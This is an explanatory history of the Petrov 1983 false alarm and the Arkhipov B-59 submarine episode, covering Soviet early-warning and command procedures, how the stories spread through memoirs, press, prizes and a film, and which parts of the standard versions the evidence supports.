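# How the Petrov and Arkhipov stories became standard examples in arms control and AI safety

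## What are the two stories, and what does a reader need to know to judge them?

Vasili Arkhipov (1926–1998) and Stanislav Petrov (1939–2017) were Soviet officers whom many articles, prize citations and talks credit with preventing nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Arkhipov was aboard a submarine that American warships had trapped in the Atlantic. In September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when computers there gave a false warning of an American missile attack. Both episodes stayed secret until the 1990s. Since then, arms-control organisations have told the stories to show how a nuclear war might start by mistake, and people concerned with AI safety have used them in arguments about what humans should let machines decide.

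The Petrov and Arkhipov stories are both refusal stories, accounts in which one person declines to pass on, approve or carry out a step towards nuclear use. Most articles and talks repeat a short, standard version of each. The testimony and documents support some parts of these standard versions and leave others in doubt, so both are presented below as versions to be tested.

### The submarine

In the standard version of the first story, US Navy ships surround the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba on 27 October 1962 and drop explosives around it. The submarine has lost contact with Moscow. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, decides that war has begun and angrily orders his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The rules require three officers to agree before he can fire. Savitsky and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, are in favour, but Arkhipov says no, persuades Savitsky to surface, and saves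 the world. Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) calls Arkhipov "the reason most people alive today exist". Whether he really held a veto is disputed.

Much of the setting is better established. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula, in the Soviet Arctic, on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each had room for 22 torpedoes and carried one with a nuclear warhead. The warhead on B-59 had a yield of about ten kilotons, somewhat less than that of the Hiroshima bomb but far more than is needed to sink a ship. The US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a non-governmental research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use them if an American attack holed the hull.

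A special directorate of the defence ministry kept most Soviet warheads in storage, separate from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, but torpedoes were an exception. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, a research project on Soviet and Russian strategic weapons, explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the crew took charge of a naval weapon once it was on board. He adds that Soviet weapons of the period did not yet have the blocking devices that later prevented unauthorised use. The use of B-59's torpedo therefore depended on the crew's instructions and their own judgement.

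The explosives that the Americans dropped were practice depth charges, small devices for signalling a submarine to surface. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon on 23 October to forbid depth-charge attacks on submarines, but allowed practice charges after talking to his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. In a White House discussion the next day, McNamara told him that the charges were so small that they could hit a submarine without damaging it, according to a transcript the Archive has published. Washington also tried to tell Moscow about the signals. The State Department's *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962) describes "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", after which a submarine should surface heading east. The Soviet submarine commanders later said that this notice never reached them.

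The signals seemed dangerous from inside the submarine. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception group on B-59, compared them to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody pounded it with a sledgehammer. In his account, the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, fourteen surface ships followed the submarine. Its batteries were nearly flat, and the temperature was 45 to 50°C in the compartments and up to 60°C in the engine room. As carbon dioxide built up, men on duty fainted one after another. After about four hours, there was a stronger blast. Captain Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff by radio, ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Orlov remembered him shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided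 to surface.

Arkhipov was chief of staff of the 69th submarine brigade, which included all four boats. Officers from the brigade's headquarters sailed with the submarines, and he was travelling on Savitsky's. Both men were captains second rank, but Savitsky commanded B-59. Some retellings wrongly call Arkhipov the commander of the flotilla, and the phrase "his nuclear torpedo" in Space Daily's headline is similarly wrong, because the torpedo was on a boat another officer commanded. Arkhipov signed *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, the text of a 1997 talk, as the brigade's former chief of staff.

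### The bunker

The second standard version begins shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a closed military site south of Moscow. Relations between the superpowers are very bad. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. A siren goes off, and a screen displays a warning that the United States has launched a missile. Warnings of four more launches follow. Petrov's duty is to report an attack to his superiors, whose duty is to retaliate with nuclear missiles. With only minutes to decide, he trusts his own judgement over the computer and reports a false alarm. No missiles arrive. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), built around an interview with Petrov, is a good example of this version. How much his decision affected events is disputed.

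Accounts also differ on whether Petrov reported the alarm. The BBC article first says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and later says he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* mentions only the decision not to report. In Podvig's reconstruction, Petrov did report to the command centre above his own. He told it that he judged the alarm to be false, and he declined to confirm the computer's warning.

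Petrov was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces and the duty officer in charge at the command centre for the early-warning satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the centre's task as validating any warning from those satellites and forwarding it to the main early-warning command centre. Petrov's job was to assess warnings. He could not launch weapons and had no authority over anyone who could.

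### From the sensor to the leader

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches. The satellites carry infrared sensors, which pick up hot exhaust almost as soon as a missile leaves the ground. Radars detect missiles and warheads later, once these have risen above the horizon, but can track them more accurately. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical principles, a crew can use one to check the other. For example, a cloud reflecting sunlight may cause a false alarm from an infrared sensor, but it will not look like a warhead on radar.

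Forden and colleagues estimated that Soviet radars might give the leadership as much as 15 minutes to decide, and that the satellites were an attempt to extend this to perhaps 30. Podvig has since argued that the satellites did not add usable decision time, because the Soviet Union lacked radars far enough forward to back them up. On either view, there was very little time to find a mistake. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, points out that such short times push a state towards almost automatic procedures, which require extraordinarily reliable sensors. The Soviet satellite system had formally entered service only in December 1982, nine months before Petrov's shift.

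Nuclear command and control is the wider set of people, rules and equipment through which a state orders, releases or holds back nuclear weapons. Podvig reconstructs the Soviet chain of 1983, largely from memoirs and interviews, roughly as follows:

1. At Serpukhov-15, computers processed the satellite data and generated an alarm. The crew checked the equipment, looked at the visual picture from the sensors and sent up an assessment.
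2. The command post of the early-warning army, which also oversaw the radars, added its own assessment and forwarded the warning.
3. The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces passed it to the General Staff.
4. The command centre of the General Staff had the authority to act on it, which meant contacting the country's leaders.
5. The leaders conferred over a secure line. Podvig believes that the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

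If those on the call agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command". This made the launch system able to carry out a launch order, which it physically could not do in peacetime, but did not itself order a launch. Some alarms apparently went all the way up the chain automatically, and the human assessments followed.

### When the missiles leave

How leaders respond to a warning depends on a choice made years earlier about when to retaliate. Suppose a large missile attack will take half an hour to arrive. Launch on warning means firing once sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Launch under attack, as Podvig uses the term for Soviet practice, means waiting for the first detonations and then firing the surviving missiles while the rest of the attack is still coming in. A deep second strike means retaliating after the attack is over, with whatever survives.

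American and Russian sources can mean different things by "launch under attack." According to the National Security Archive (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch on warning and launch under attack identically during the Cold War, so in an American document the second phrase usually means firing before impact. Russian has separate terms for all three policies. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) relies on Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet military-industrial administration, who insisted that the order to launch under attack could go out only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

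Missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, but if they are launched on warning of an attack, the attacker gains little by hitting the empty silos. Harold Brown, later US defence secretary, argued in 1970 that this possibility would make a strike on American silos "relatively risky and unattractive". The objection is that sensors make mistakes and missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back. William Odom, a White House military adviser, wrote in 1979 that American warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. Paul Nitze, another veteran official, thought the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The United States kept the option anyway, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), both it and Russia continued to plan for launch on warning. This helps to explain why people still discuss a false alarm from 1983.

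Much of the Petrov story depends on which policy the Soviet Union followed that year. If its leaders were prepared to fire on warning, a mistaken report from the bunker could have contributed to a launch within minutes. If they meant to wait for detonations, a false alarm alone could not have led to a launch. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of quick-launch postures, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved. Podvig holds that the Soviet Union had chosen a deep second strike and was only beginning to move towards launch under attack in the early 1980s.

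B-59 was outside this system. Launch on warning concerns long-range forces that leaders direct from a capital, whereas Savitsky, the submarine's captain, had a short-range weapon aboard and no working link to Moscow. Petrov and Arkhipov were therefore in almost opposite positions. Petrov had no weapon and sat at the bottom of a long chain, where several command centres above him could still have caught an error. Arkhipov was a few steps from a weapon, and nobody within reach had authority over Savitsky except, perhaps, Arkhipov himself. We can therefore learn little about one system from evidence about how the other worked.

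### What it means for a story to become standard

The Petrov and Arkhipov stories are standard examples because institutions repeat them, people commemorate them on particular dates, and writers cite them as evidence in arguments about policy. Many other Cold War accidents are known mainly to specialists.

The Petrov story shows all three habits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, tells it in two short paragraphs in *The Man Who Saved the World*. Physics Today published *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) on 26 September, the anniversary of the alarm. The rationalist and effective-altruist communities, two overlapping movements concerned with clear reasoning and doing the most good, mark that date as Petrov Day. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms and near-harms from automated systems, has an entry for the alarm. Forden and colleagues ended their account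 by urging caution about the warning systems that the United States and Russia were still operating.

Arkhipov's story became widely known later, mostly through anniversaries of the missile crisis. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and nuclear risk, then gave both men the same prize, a year apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | B-59 surfaces among US warships |
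| 26 September 1983 | False alarm at Serpukhov-15 |
| 1993 | A retired Soviet general publishes a memoir that covers the 1983 alarm |
| 1995 | A Moscow newspaper reports the B-59 incident |
| October 1997 | Arkhipov speaks about the voyage at a Moscow conference |
| October 2002 | A conference in Havana brings B-59 to international attention |
| 2007 | The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes Petrov Day |
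| May 2017 | Petrov dies; the news becomes public in September |
| October 2017 | Arkhipov posthumously receives the first Future of Life Award |
| September 2018 | Petrov posthumously receives the same award |
| October 2022 | Arkhipov's 1997 talk appears in English |
| May 2026 | Space Daily retells the Arkhipov story |

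## How did the Petrov story reach the public?

For about ten years after the false alarm, hardly anyone outside the Soviet military knew about it. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev (1919–2005) ended the secrecy. He had commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence forces from 1967 to 1986. The early-warning satellites were part of his command, and he was one of the first to hear Petrov's account of the night.

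### A memoir in a military journal

Writers disagree about when Votintsev made the story public. The Moscow Times' *Stanislav Petrov, Who Saved the World from Nuclear Holocaust, Died in May* (2017) puts the end of the secrecy in 1993. De Oliva (2017), in *Death of the man 'who saved the world'*, a Euronews obituary, gives 1998, and the US National Park Service gives the late 1990s. According to Harrison Smith's *Washington Post* obituary (2017), the story received wide attention only in the late 1990s, after Votintsev had published a memoir. That is accurate, but readers could easily assume that the memoir also dates from those years.

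The bibliographic record supports 1993. Votintsev's memoir, whose title translates as "Unknown Troops of a Vanished Superpower", ran in issues 8 to 11 of the Russian *Military History Journal* that year. The reference is in General V. M. Smirnov's foreword to *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility", 2019), a volume that A. F. Pozdeev compiled for Votintsev's centenary. Smirnov calls the memoir a classic, and perhaps the first honest material about Votintsev to appear. He led the forces Votintsev had led, from 1992 to 2001, and was much better placed to know the date than foreign obituary writers working to a deadline.

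Votintsev had already begun speaking to the press. *Pravda* published his views on the future of the space-defence forces in December 1992, and JPRS, the American government's translation service, listed the article in *Central Eurasia Military Affairs* (1993). Nothing suggests that he mentioned the 1983 alarm in the article.

The memoir was published in 1993, and newspapers began covering the story around 1998. The five-year gap is not very surprising, because the memoir came out in instalments in a specialist journal, around the time President Yeltsin's tanks were shelling the Russian parliament.

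Votintsev was not a neutral witness, since he was responsible for the satellites that failed. In February 1984, less than five months after the alarm, the Soviet leadership made him a Hero of Socialist Labour for strengthening the country's defences. Petrov received nothing, though Votintsev later maintained that the army had "duly noted" Petrov's correct actions. Petrov remembered that the general promised him a reward, and that he was then reprimanded for not writing up the incident in the log. He thought the army could not reward him without punishing the people who had built the faulty system. Smirnov says Votintsev never kept a diary, so the memoir presumably relied a good deal on his memory of events ten years earlier.

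### Newspapers and television, 1998 to 2000

Several popular articles appeared in 1998. The Russian broadcaster RT later wrote that Votintsev "spoke out" that year and that the German tabloid *Bild* reported what Petrov had done. (The quotation comes from a copy of RT's obituary on the fan forum Morrissey-solo, *'I was just doing my job'*.) De Oliva's version is so close to RT's, down to the odd word "superintendent" for Votintsev, that the two probably count as one source. In Russia, the magazine *Vlast* also ran an article in 1998. In Britain, the *Daily Mail* followed on 7 October and the BBC on 21 October, according to a list of sources compiled by Bright Star Sound, a website that campaigned for Petrov's recognition.

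Karl Schumacher, a political activist from Oberhausen in western Germany, wrote on his blog that when he read the *Bild* report he felt "as if struck by thunder" and had to do something for Petrov. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that he travelled to Russia that year and found Petrov living in a flat in Fryazino, a town north-east of Moscow. Schumacher invited him to Oberhausen so that people there could hear the story, and Petrov visited in 1999. The two men stayed friends, and the public eventually learned of Petrov's death through Schumacher.

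On 10 February 1999, a few months after the first articles, the *Washington Post*'s Moscow correspondent, David Hoffman, published the interview that English-language writers quote most often. Petrov described fifteen seconds of shock after the alarms went off, and "a funny feeling in my gut" that the warning was wrong. He also reasoned that nobody starts a war "with only five missiles".

A less often repeated detail from that interview is that an alert had already gone automatically to General Staff headquarters before Petrov made up his mind. *Peace Magazine*, a Canadian quarterly, included this in a note it added to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint of an earlier article. Forden and his co-authors also thought the warnings might have gone up automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was telephoning him for more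 information. The popular idea that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors therefore contradicts some of the earliest detailed reporting in English.

Hoffman published a companion article on the same day about the decay of Russia's early-warning satellites. Pavel Podvig, then a researcher at the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, had told him that only three satellites were working and that the main group was blind for about seven hours a day. The centre's *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System* records the reaction. A State Department spokesman said that Washington was concerned. Major General Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a Russian defence ministry institute, declined to discuss the hours of blindness on television, joking that he would have to give his next interview from a Siberian jail. Unnamed defence ministry sources suggested that supporters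 of American missile defence had paid for the claims. Podvig thought the article had gone too far in presenting the system as close to collapse.

American readers thus learned about Petrov in connection with a current worry. A Soviet satellite had mistaken sunlight for missiles in 1983, so they had reason to ask what a half-working Russian system might do in 1999. Arms-control specialists could use the story immediately, which must have helped it last longer than most newspaper features. Hoffman returned to it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), his Pulitzer Prize-winning history of the end of the Cold War arms race.

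Other outlets soon covered the story. In June 1999, *People* magazine printed a photograph of Petrov and his son Dmitri, and Bright Star Sound has reproduced the photograph. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published the original article by Forden and his co-authors in March 2000. That November, Bruce Blair, the critic of keeping missiles ready for quick launch, told *Dateline NBC* that the alarm was "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". Bright Star Sound put his remark near the top of a page about the incident.

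Retelling introduced mistakes. In 2003, Glen Pedersen wrote an article for Bright Star Sound based on reports by the *Daily Mail*, BBC, *Washington Post* and *Dateline NBC*. He described the word "Start" flashing in front of Petrov and presumably took it as an instruction to begin a Soviet counterstrike. But *start* is the ordinary Russian word for a rocket launch, and Smith quotes Petrov describing a screen with the word "launch" on it. The screen was reporting a launch of American missiles.

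### From gifts to prizes

Many of these early accounts emphasised Petrov's poverty. When *Peace Magazine* reprinted the article in 2001, he was living on a pension of about $55 a month. The magazine asked readers for money, which a friend in Moscow would deliver to him. Smith writes that Petrov at one point grew potatoes outside his apartment block to feed his family, and for a time made soup by boiling a leather belt. The first formal honour he received also came from a wish to help him.

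On 21 May 2004, the Association of World Citizens, a peace organisation based in San Francisco, gave Petrov its World Citizen Award for "the part he played in averting a catastrophe". The award came with a trophy and $1,000, worth about a year and a half of his 2001 pension. Lebedev (2004), in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized*, reported that the association had raised the money through its website. Arseny Roginsky, director of the Russian human rights organisation Memorial, presented the award on the association's behalf at the office of the newspaper *Moscow News*. Roginsky said the only regret was that the association had not acknowledged Petrov years earlier.

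CBS News covered the ceremony but made a serious error. It reported that Petrov had to decide whether to "launch missiles in retaliation" and chose not to begin an attack, but he had no missiles to launch. CBS credited this part of its account to the 1998 article in *Vlast*, so the mistake may have been the magazine's or may have been introduced later. A month after the CBS report, Douglas Mattern of the Association of World Citizens, which had given the award, quoted the coverage in his own account. *Forgotten Hero Honored* (2004) opens with the CBS headline, "Man Honored for Averting Nuclear War", though Mattern himself wrote only that Petrov "may have" avoided a war.

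The association honoured Petrov again on 19 January 2006, this time at the United Nations headquarters in New York. Many later articles say he was honoured "at the United Nations", which can give the false impression that the UN gave the prize. The Moscow Times describes the prize as a crystal statuette of a hand holding a globe, inscribed "To the man who prevented a nuclear war", and doesn't mention any money. Russia's mission to the UN put out a statement for the occasion denying that one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. The next day Petrov met the retired American newsreader Walter Cronkite at Cronkite's CBS office.

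Larger institutions then honoured Petrov, mostly in Germany. On 24 February 2012, in Baden-Baden, he received the German Media Award for 2011 from the market-research company Media Control. Earlier winners had included heads of state. He shared the award with the Afghan educator Sakena Yacoobi, the Palestinian pastor Mitri Raheb and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize. On 17 February 2013, he received the Dresden Peace Prize, which came with €25,000, from the association Friends of Dresden. The Moscow Times notes that Mikhail Gorbachev was the only Russian to have won it before him.

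Petrov and Gorbachev were together again in Berlin on 9 November 2014, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the fall of the Wall. At a gala held by Cinema for Peace, a foundation that promotes films on humanitarian subjects, Bill Roedy, a former head of MTV's international channels, gave Petrov an "Unsung Hero Award". Petrov had at least four prizes by then, so he was no longer entirely unrecognised. In *Thoughts on Stanislav Petrov’s Impact After His Death*, Roedy later placed him among people far down the chain of command who get the chance to save the world. Petrov's largest cash award, $50,000 from the Future of Life Institute, came after his death, as Tegmark (2018) reported in *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*.

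### The film

Petrov's trips to America also supplied much of the material for *The Man Who Saved the World*, a 110-minute Danish film that Peter Anthony wrote and directed. It combines documentary footage of the elderly Petrov and his interpreter, Galina Kalinina, on their travels with staged scenes set in 1983, in which the actor Sergey Shnyryov plays him. In the film, Petrov visits the UN and meets the actor Kevin Costner. The Daily Star's *'The man who saved the world' dies in Russia* lists Robert De Niro and Matt Damon among the other Hollywood stars he met in these years.

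Juries disagreed about whether the film was a documentary or fiction. The Danish Film Academy named it the best documentary feature of its year, while the Woodstock Film Festival in New York State gave it an honourable mention as a narrative feature, a category for fiction. The difference matters because a viewer who wants to know what happened in the bunker has to separate Petrov's recollections from scenes that a director wrote for actors.

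Petrov visited the United States at least twice, although summaries of the film describe a single trip in 2006. The UN ceremony was in January 2006, and in May 2007 he spent two days at the Minuteman Missile National Historic Site, a preserved launch complex in South Dakota. According to the National Park Service, which runs the site, he said he would never have imagined seeing one of "the enemy's securest sites".

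Anthony worked on the project for about ten years. He has said Petrov was difficult to film, partly because a Soviet officer of his generation could have gone to a prison camp for disclosing secrets, and partly because Petrov had little interest in discussing his feelings. The film was on the programme of the Hot Docs festival in Toronto in April 2013, but most obituaries date it to 2014, when it opened at Woodstock in October. Moscow audiences first saw it in February 2018, nine months after Petrov's death.

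News-agency reports of Petrov's death, including DW's *Soviet officer who averted nuclear war with US dies* (2017), quoted one of his lines from the film, "I categorically refused to be guilty of starting World War III". Anthony, the film's director, also became a source for journalists. He told the *Washington Post* that Petrov was on duty that night only because another officer was sick. Anthony did not invent the claim, since Bright Star Sound had said as early as 2003 that Petrov was not originally on the rota. But he knew about that night from interviews, and had then staged it with an actor.

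### A death that took four months to become news

Petrov died at home in Fryazino on 19 May 2017, aged 77. No newspaper reported it. On 7 September, Schumacher telephoned to wish Petrov a happy birthday, and Petrov's son Dmitri told him that his father had died. Schumacher wrote an obituary on his blog. The regional newspaper *WAZ*, which covers Oberhausen, then reported the news, and by 18 September it had reached The Moscow Times and news organisations around the world. Agence France-Presse confirmed the death with Dmitri.

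Most of the obituaries that followed tell the standard version, but their differences are often on important points. The BBC wrote that Petrov reported nothing, while The Moscow Times wrote that he reported a false alarm. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War, Feared History*, also wrote that he told his commanders the warning was false. The obituaries also differ on how much time he had. The Moscow Times and De Oliva gave him fifteen minutes, while Smith wrote that he took five to decide.

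Several writers confused radar with the satellites that mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles. The Moscow Times says Petrov spotted "a blip on a radar", and De Oliva attributes the satellites' mistake to radar. Ground radar had shown no sign of an attack, and Smith lists this among Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. A reader who thinks radar raised the alarm will therefore miss one of the better reasons to doubt it.

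Smith also writes that Soviet procedure had a computer, not an officer, decide whether missiles were coming, and that Petrov "thwarted" this arrangement. This fits badly with Podvig's reconstruction, in which the duty crew had to assess each warning themselves. If Podvig is right, Petrov was following the procedure as intended, at least in that respect.

Accounts differ on how the army treated Petrov. Smith calls him a "pariah" and a scapegoat whose career the decision destroyed. The Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that publishes a monthly journal on weapons policy, said only that he was reprimanded for allegedly faulty documentation. Petrov himself said that the army had neither rewarded nor punished him, and that nobody had forced him out. After leaving the service in 1984, he went to work for the institute that had developed the early-warning system, which also suggests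 he was not an outcast.

The timing probably helped the obituaries spread. In the summer of 2017, President Trump was threatening North Korea with "fire and fury", and in the week that Petrov's death became public, Russia began military exercises that observers expected to include a simulated nuclear strike. Shuster connected both to Petrov in *Time*. Adam Schiff, then a Democratic congressman from California, wrote on Twitter that "times of nuclear tension call for careful restraint" and called Petrov the man who had saved the world.

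Petrov had disliked this sort of praise. When Shuster called him in 2015 and mentioned his heroism, he answered "Nonsense!" and said he had just been doing his job. He put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50. The lesson he most wanted to pass on was that people still had to order a launch, and "a person can always make a mistake". Petrov, who had helped install the warning system, seems to have worried about human error at least as much as faulty machines, although most of the obituaries describe a wise man correcting a faulty machine.

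### When did Petrov's wife find out?

On one small point the accounts conflict so plainly that a reader can see how unreliable the retellings are. Petrov married his wife, Raisa, in 1973, and she died of cancer in 1997. Writers have given at least four versions of what she knew about the alarm:

- De Oliva writes that Petrov did not tell her before she died.
- RT's obituary, as Morrissey-solo reproduces it, says that even Raisa, "who died in 1997", knew nothing until 1998, when Votintsev spoke out.
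- Anthony told the *Washington Post* that a *Pravda* journalist knocked at the family's door and informed her that her husband had saved the world from nuclear war. Petrov slammed the door and told her, at least at first, that the reporter was lying. He was afraid that somebody was testing him. Until then, Anthony said, she had believed that he was a pilot.
- Petrov, in an interview for the film, said that his late wife had known nothing for ten years. When she asked him what he had done, he replied, "Nothing. I did nothing."

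RT's version is impossible because Raisa could not have learned anything in 1998. Most likely, the writer assumed she found out that year because everybody else did. De Oliva's sentence may contain a less obvious form of the same mistake, but it could also be literally true if Petrov never told her and she heard it from someone else.

Petrov's version deserves the most weight because he was there and it agrees with the bibliographic record. The year 1993 was ten years after the alarm and the year of Votintsev's memoir. Raisa was alive then, and a reporter might well have come looking for the officer on duty. Anthony's story also fits this date. *Pravda* had published Votintsev in December 1992, so a visitor from that paper is plausible, though no known article links the two.

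The detail about the pilot is harder to believe. Raisa had met Petrov at a military base in Kamchatka, where she worked as a cinema operator, and by the time of the memoir he had been out of uniform for years and had worked at a research institute. She may, however, have known only that his job was secret and had something to do with aircraft. The slammed door could be accurate, or it could have been embellished as Petrov told the story to a film-maker and the film-maker told it to a newspaper. It seems fairly safe to say that Raisa learned of the alarm before she died, that she did not hear of it first from her husband, and that he played it down when she asked.

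## Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Without Petrov, the Soviet Union probably still would not have launched its missiles. He judged the alarm correctly under great pressure and told the people who needed to know. But several command centres stood between his bunker and any decision to launch, and according to the best available account of Soviet procedure, the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions before firing. The smaller claims in the standard version of the story are easier to check, and most of them are wrong or exaggerated.

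Nearly all the evidence is testimony. Petrov gave interviews for years, and Votintsev, his commander, described the events in the 1993 memoir and later to a reporter. Podvig describes documents on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. Petrov made no entry in the log during the alarm, so the most obvious written record is missing too.

### Did he disobey orders?

The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL writes that Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, and adds, "But he didn't." The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says he acted "despite protocol". Petrov knew the protocol unusually well because he had helped to write it. He told the Danish journalist Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, that he normally worked as deputy head of an analysis department and had written the instructions for the technical staff.

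Reporters understood those instructions differently. According to a December 2004 interview carried by the American newspaper Sun Journal, Petrov was supposed to confirm an incoming attack to his superiors. Lebedev, who interviewed him the same year, wrote that he could either declare the alarm false or give the computer the go-ahead. Lebedev's version fits the job better. The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), David Hoffman's interview with Petrov, describes his role as evaluating the incoming data, and there is little point in having an officer evaluate warnings if he may never reject one.

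The army's reaction also suggests that Petrov did not disobey orders. Votintsev called his actions correct. Petrov thought the commission that investigated the alarm was looking for a scapegoat, but it reprimanded him only over the log. If he had broken the rules on reporting an attack, the commission would have had a much more serious charge to bring.

Petrov did contradict the computer, which took some courage. Podvig wrote in 2022 for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that the satellites' designers were particularly proud of having computers make the assessment instead of people. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported a launch if they had been on duty. He had been less sure in 2004, when he told Libak that it was "difficult to know if others would have acted differently". His 2004 answer seems safer, since none of his colleagues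 ever faced the same choice.

### Did he keep the warning from his superiors?

According to NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, Petrov "decided not to report this to his superiors". Sweeney (2022) also writes in the *Miami Herald* article *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that he chose not to notify them. This claim is the weakest in the standard version, and Petrov repeatedly contradicted it.

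Petrov told Hoffman in 1999 that the alert went automatically to the General Staff. A report of a single launch did not normally go straight there, but that night the reports came too fast. Petrov also told Libak that the duty officer at the main early-warning command post, about 100 kilometres away, received the alarm automatically. Petrov picked up the encrypted line and blurted out, "This is insane." The officer replied that he could see it too, and told Petrov to take it easy and do his job. A few minutes later Petrov rang back to report a false alarm.

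Votintsev's account agrees on the main point. He said that Petrov told all the command posts "literally within a minute" that the information was false. Petrov's own estimate of a little under five minutes from the start of the alarm is probably more accurate, because Votintsev heard the story only after he had hurried to the bunker.

One source disagrees about how far the alarm travelled. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, classes the episode as a fault in one subsystem that sent no false warning to the "notified control points", apparently the higher headquarters. Hoffman and Podvig both say an alert reached the General Staff. Perhaps the list counts only formal warnings from the early-warning system as a whole, and the General Staff received something less than that. Even according to this list, the satellite data reached the early-warning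 command post, so Petrov's immediate superiors received the alarm in every version. The mistaken claim that Petrov did not report the alarm may have started as a shortened version of a true one, that he did not report an attack.

### Was it a gut feeling?

*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), on the History Channel's website, still says that Petrov "trusted his intuition". The idea goes back to his remark to Hoffman about his gut. But in the same interview he also gave reasons: there were few missiles, the ground radars had detected nothing, and he knew that the satellite system was "raw" and that its builders had rushed it into service.

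Petrov gave Libak more technical reasons for doubting the alarm. A real launch appeared on the monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped streak that grew longer before it vanished behind the curve of the Earth. Petrov had watched many American test and space launches, but this time he saw no streak. He had also noticed, just before midnight, that the line between day and night crossed the middle of the United States as the satellite came into position, and he thought the sudden change in light might upset its calculations. His political argument was that the Americans had no national missile defence and could expect to lose at least half their population in a Soviet counterattack. He thought them "a militant nation, but not a suicidal one".

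These reasons are not equally good. The radars' silence can only have been weak evidence. Lebedev reported that the satellites had a lead of about fifteen minutes over the radars, and Petrov made up his mind in under five, so the radars would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real. The missing streak was much better evidence, and Podvig also treats the failed visual check as important. Hoffman's 1999 article does not mention the line between day and night, and by 2004 Petrov had known for years that sunlight caused the alarm, so he may have remembered the line as more of a clue than it had been. In Libak's account, Petrov saw a launch from a base on the American east coast, a long way from any Minuteman field, so either his memory was faulty or something went wrong in translation.

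Petrov's reasons did not make him certain. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, which fits the even odds he later gave. Hoffman wrote that the decision rested partly on a guess, which seems about right, though Petrov was an engineer who knew the system well.

### What did the satellite see?

The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors. Forden and colleagues worked out in 2000 how this could have happened even though the satellite's designers had taken steps to prevent it.

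The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, belonged to a network called Oko ("eye"). Each Oko satellite orbited the Earth every twelve hours on a very elongated path, between about 1,200 and 32,000 kilometres up. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe. From there it viewed the American missile fields from the side, almost along the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile stood out against black space.

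The sideways view also reduced glare. Forden and colleagues believed that the sensors were tuned to infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, at which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a rocket's exhaust shine brightly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from low clouds or the ground would have to cross a long stretch of air before it reached the satellite, so the Earth looked fairly dark. But the satellite could not detect a missile until it had climbed out of the lower atmosphere, a delay of about a minute.

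Three things seem to have defeated this arrangement on 26 September:

- **The position of the Sun.** Cosmos 1382 was just reaching its highest point. A straight line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have continued out into space and hit the Sun at the moment the siren sounded.
- **The season.** Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction. Near the autumn equinox the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted like mirrors, sending far more light towards the sensors.
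- **The height of the clouds.** Very high clouds sit above most of the absorbing air, so their reflections would have reached the satellite much less dimmed.

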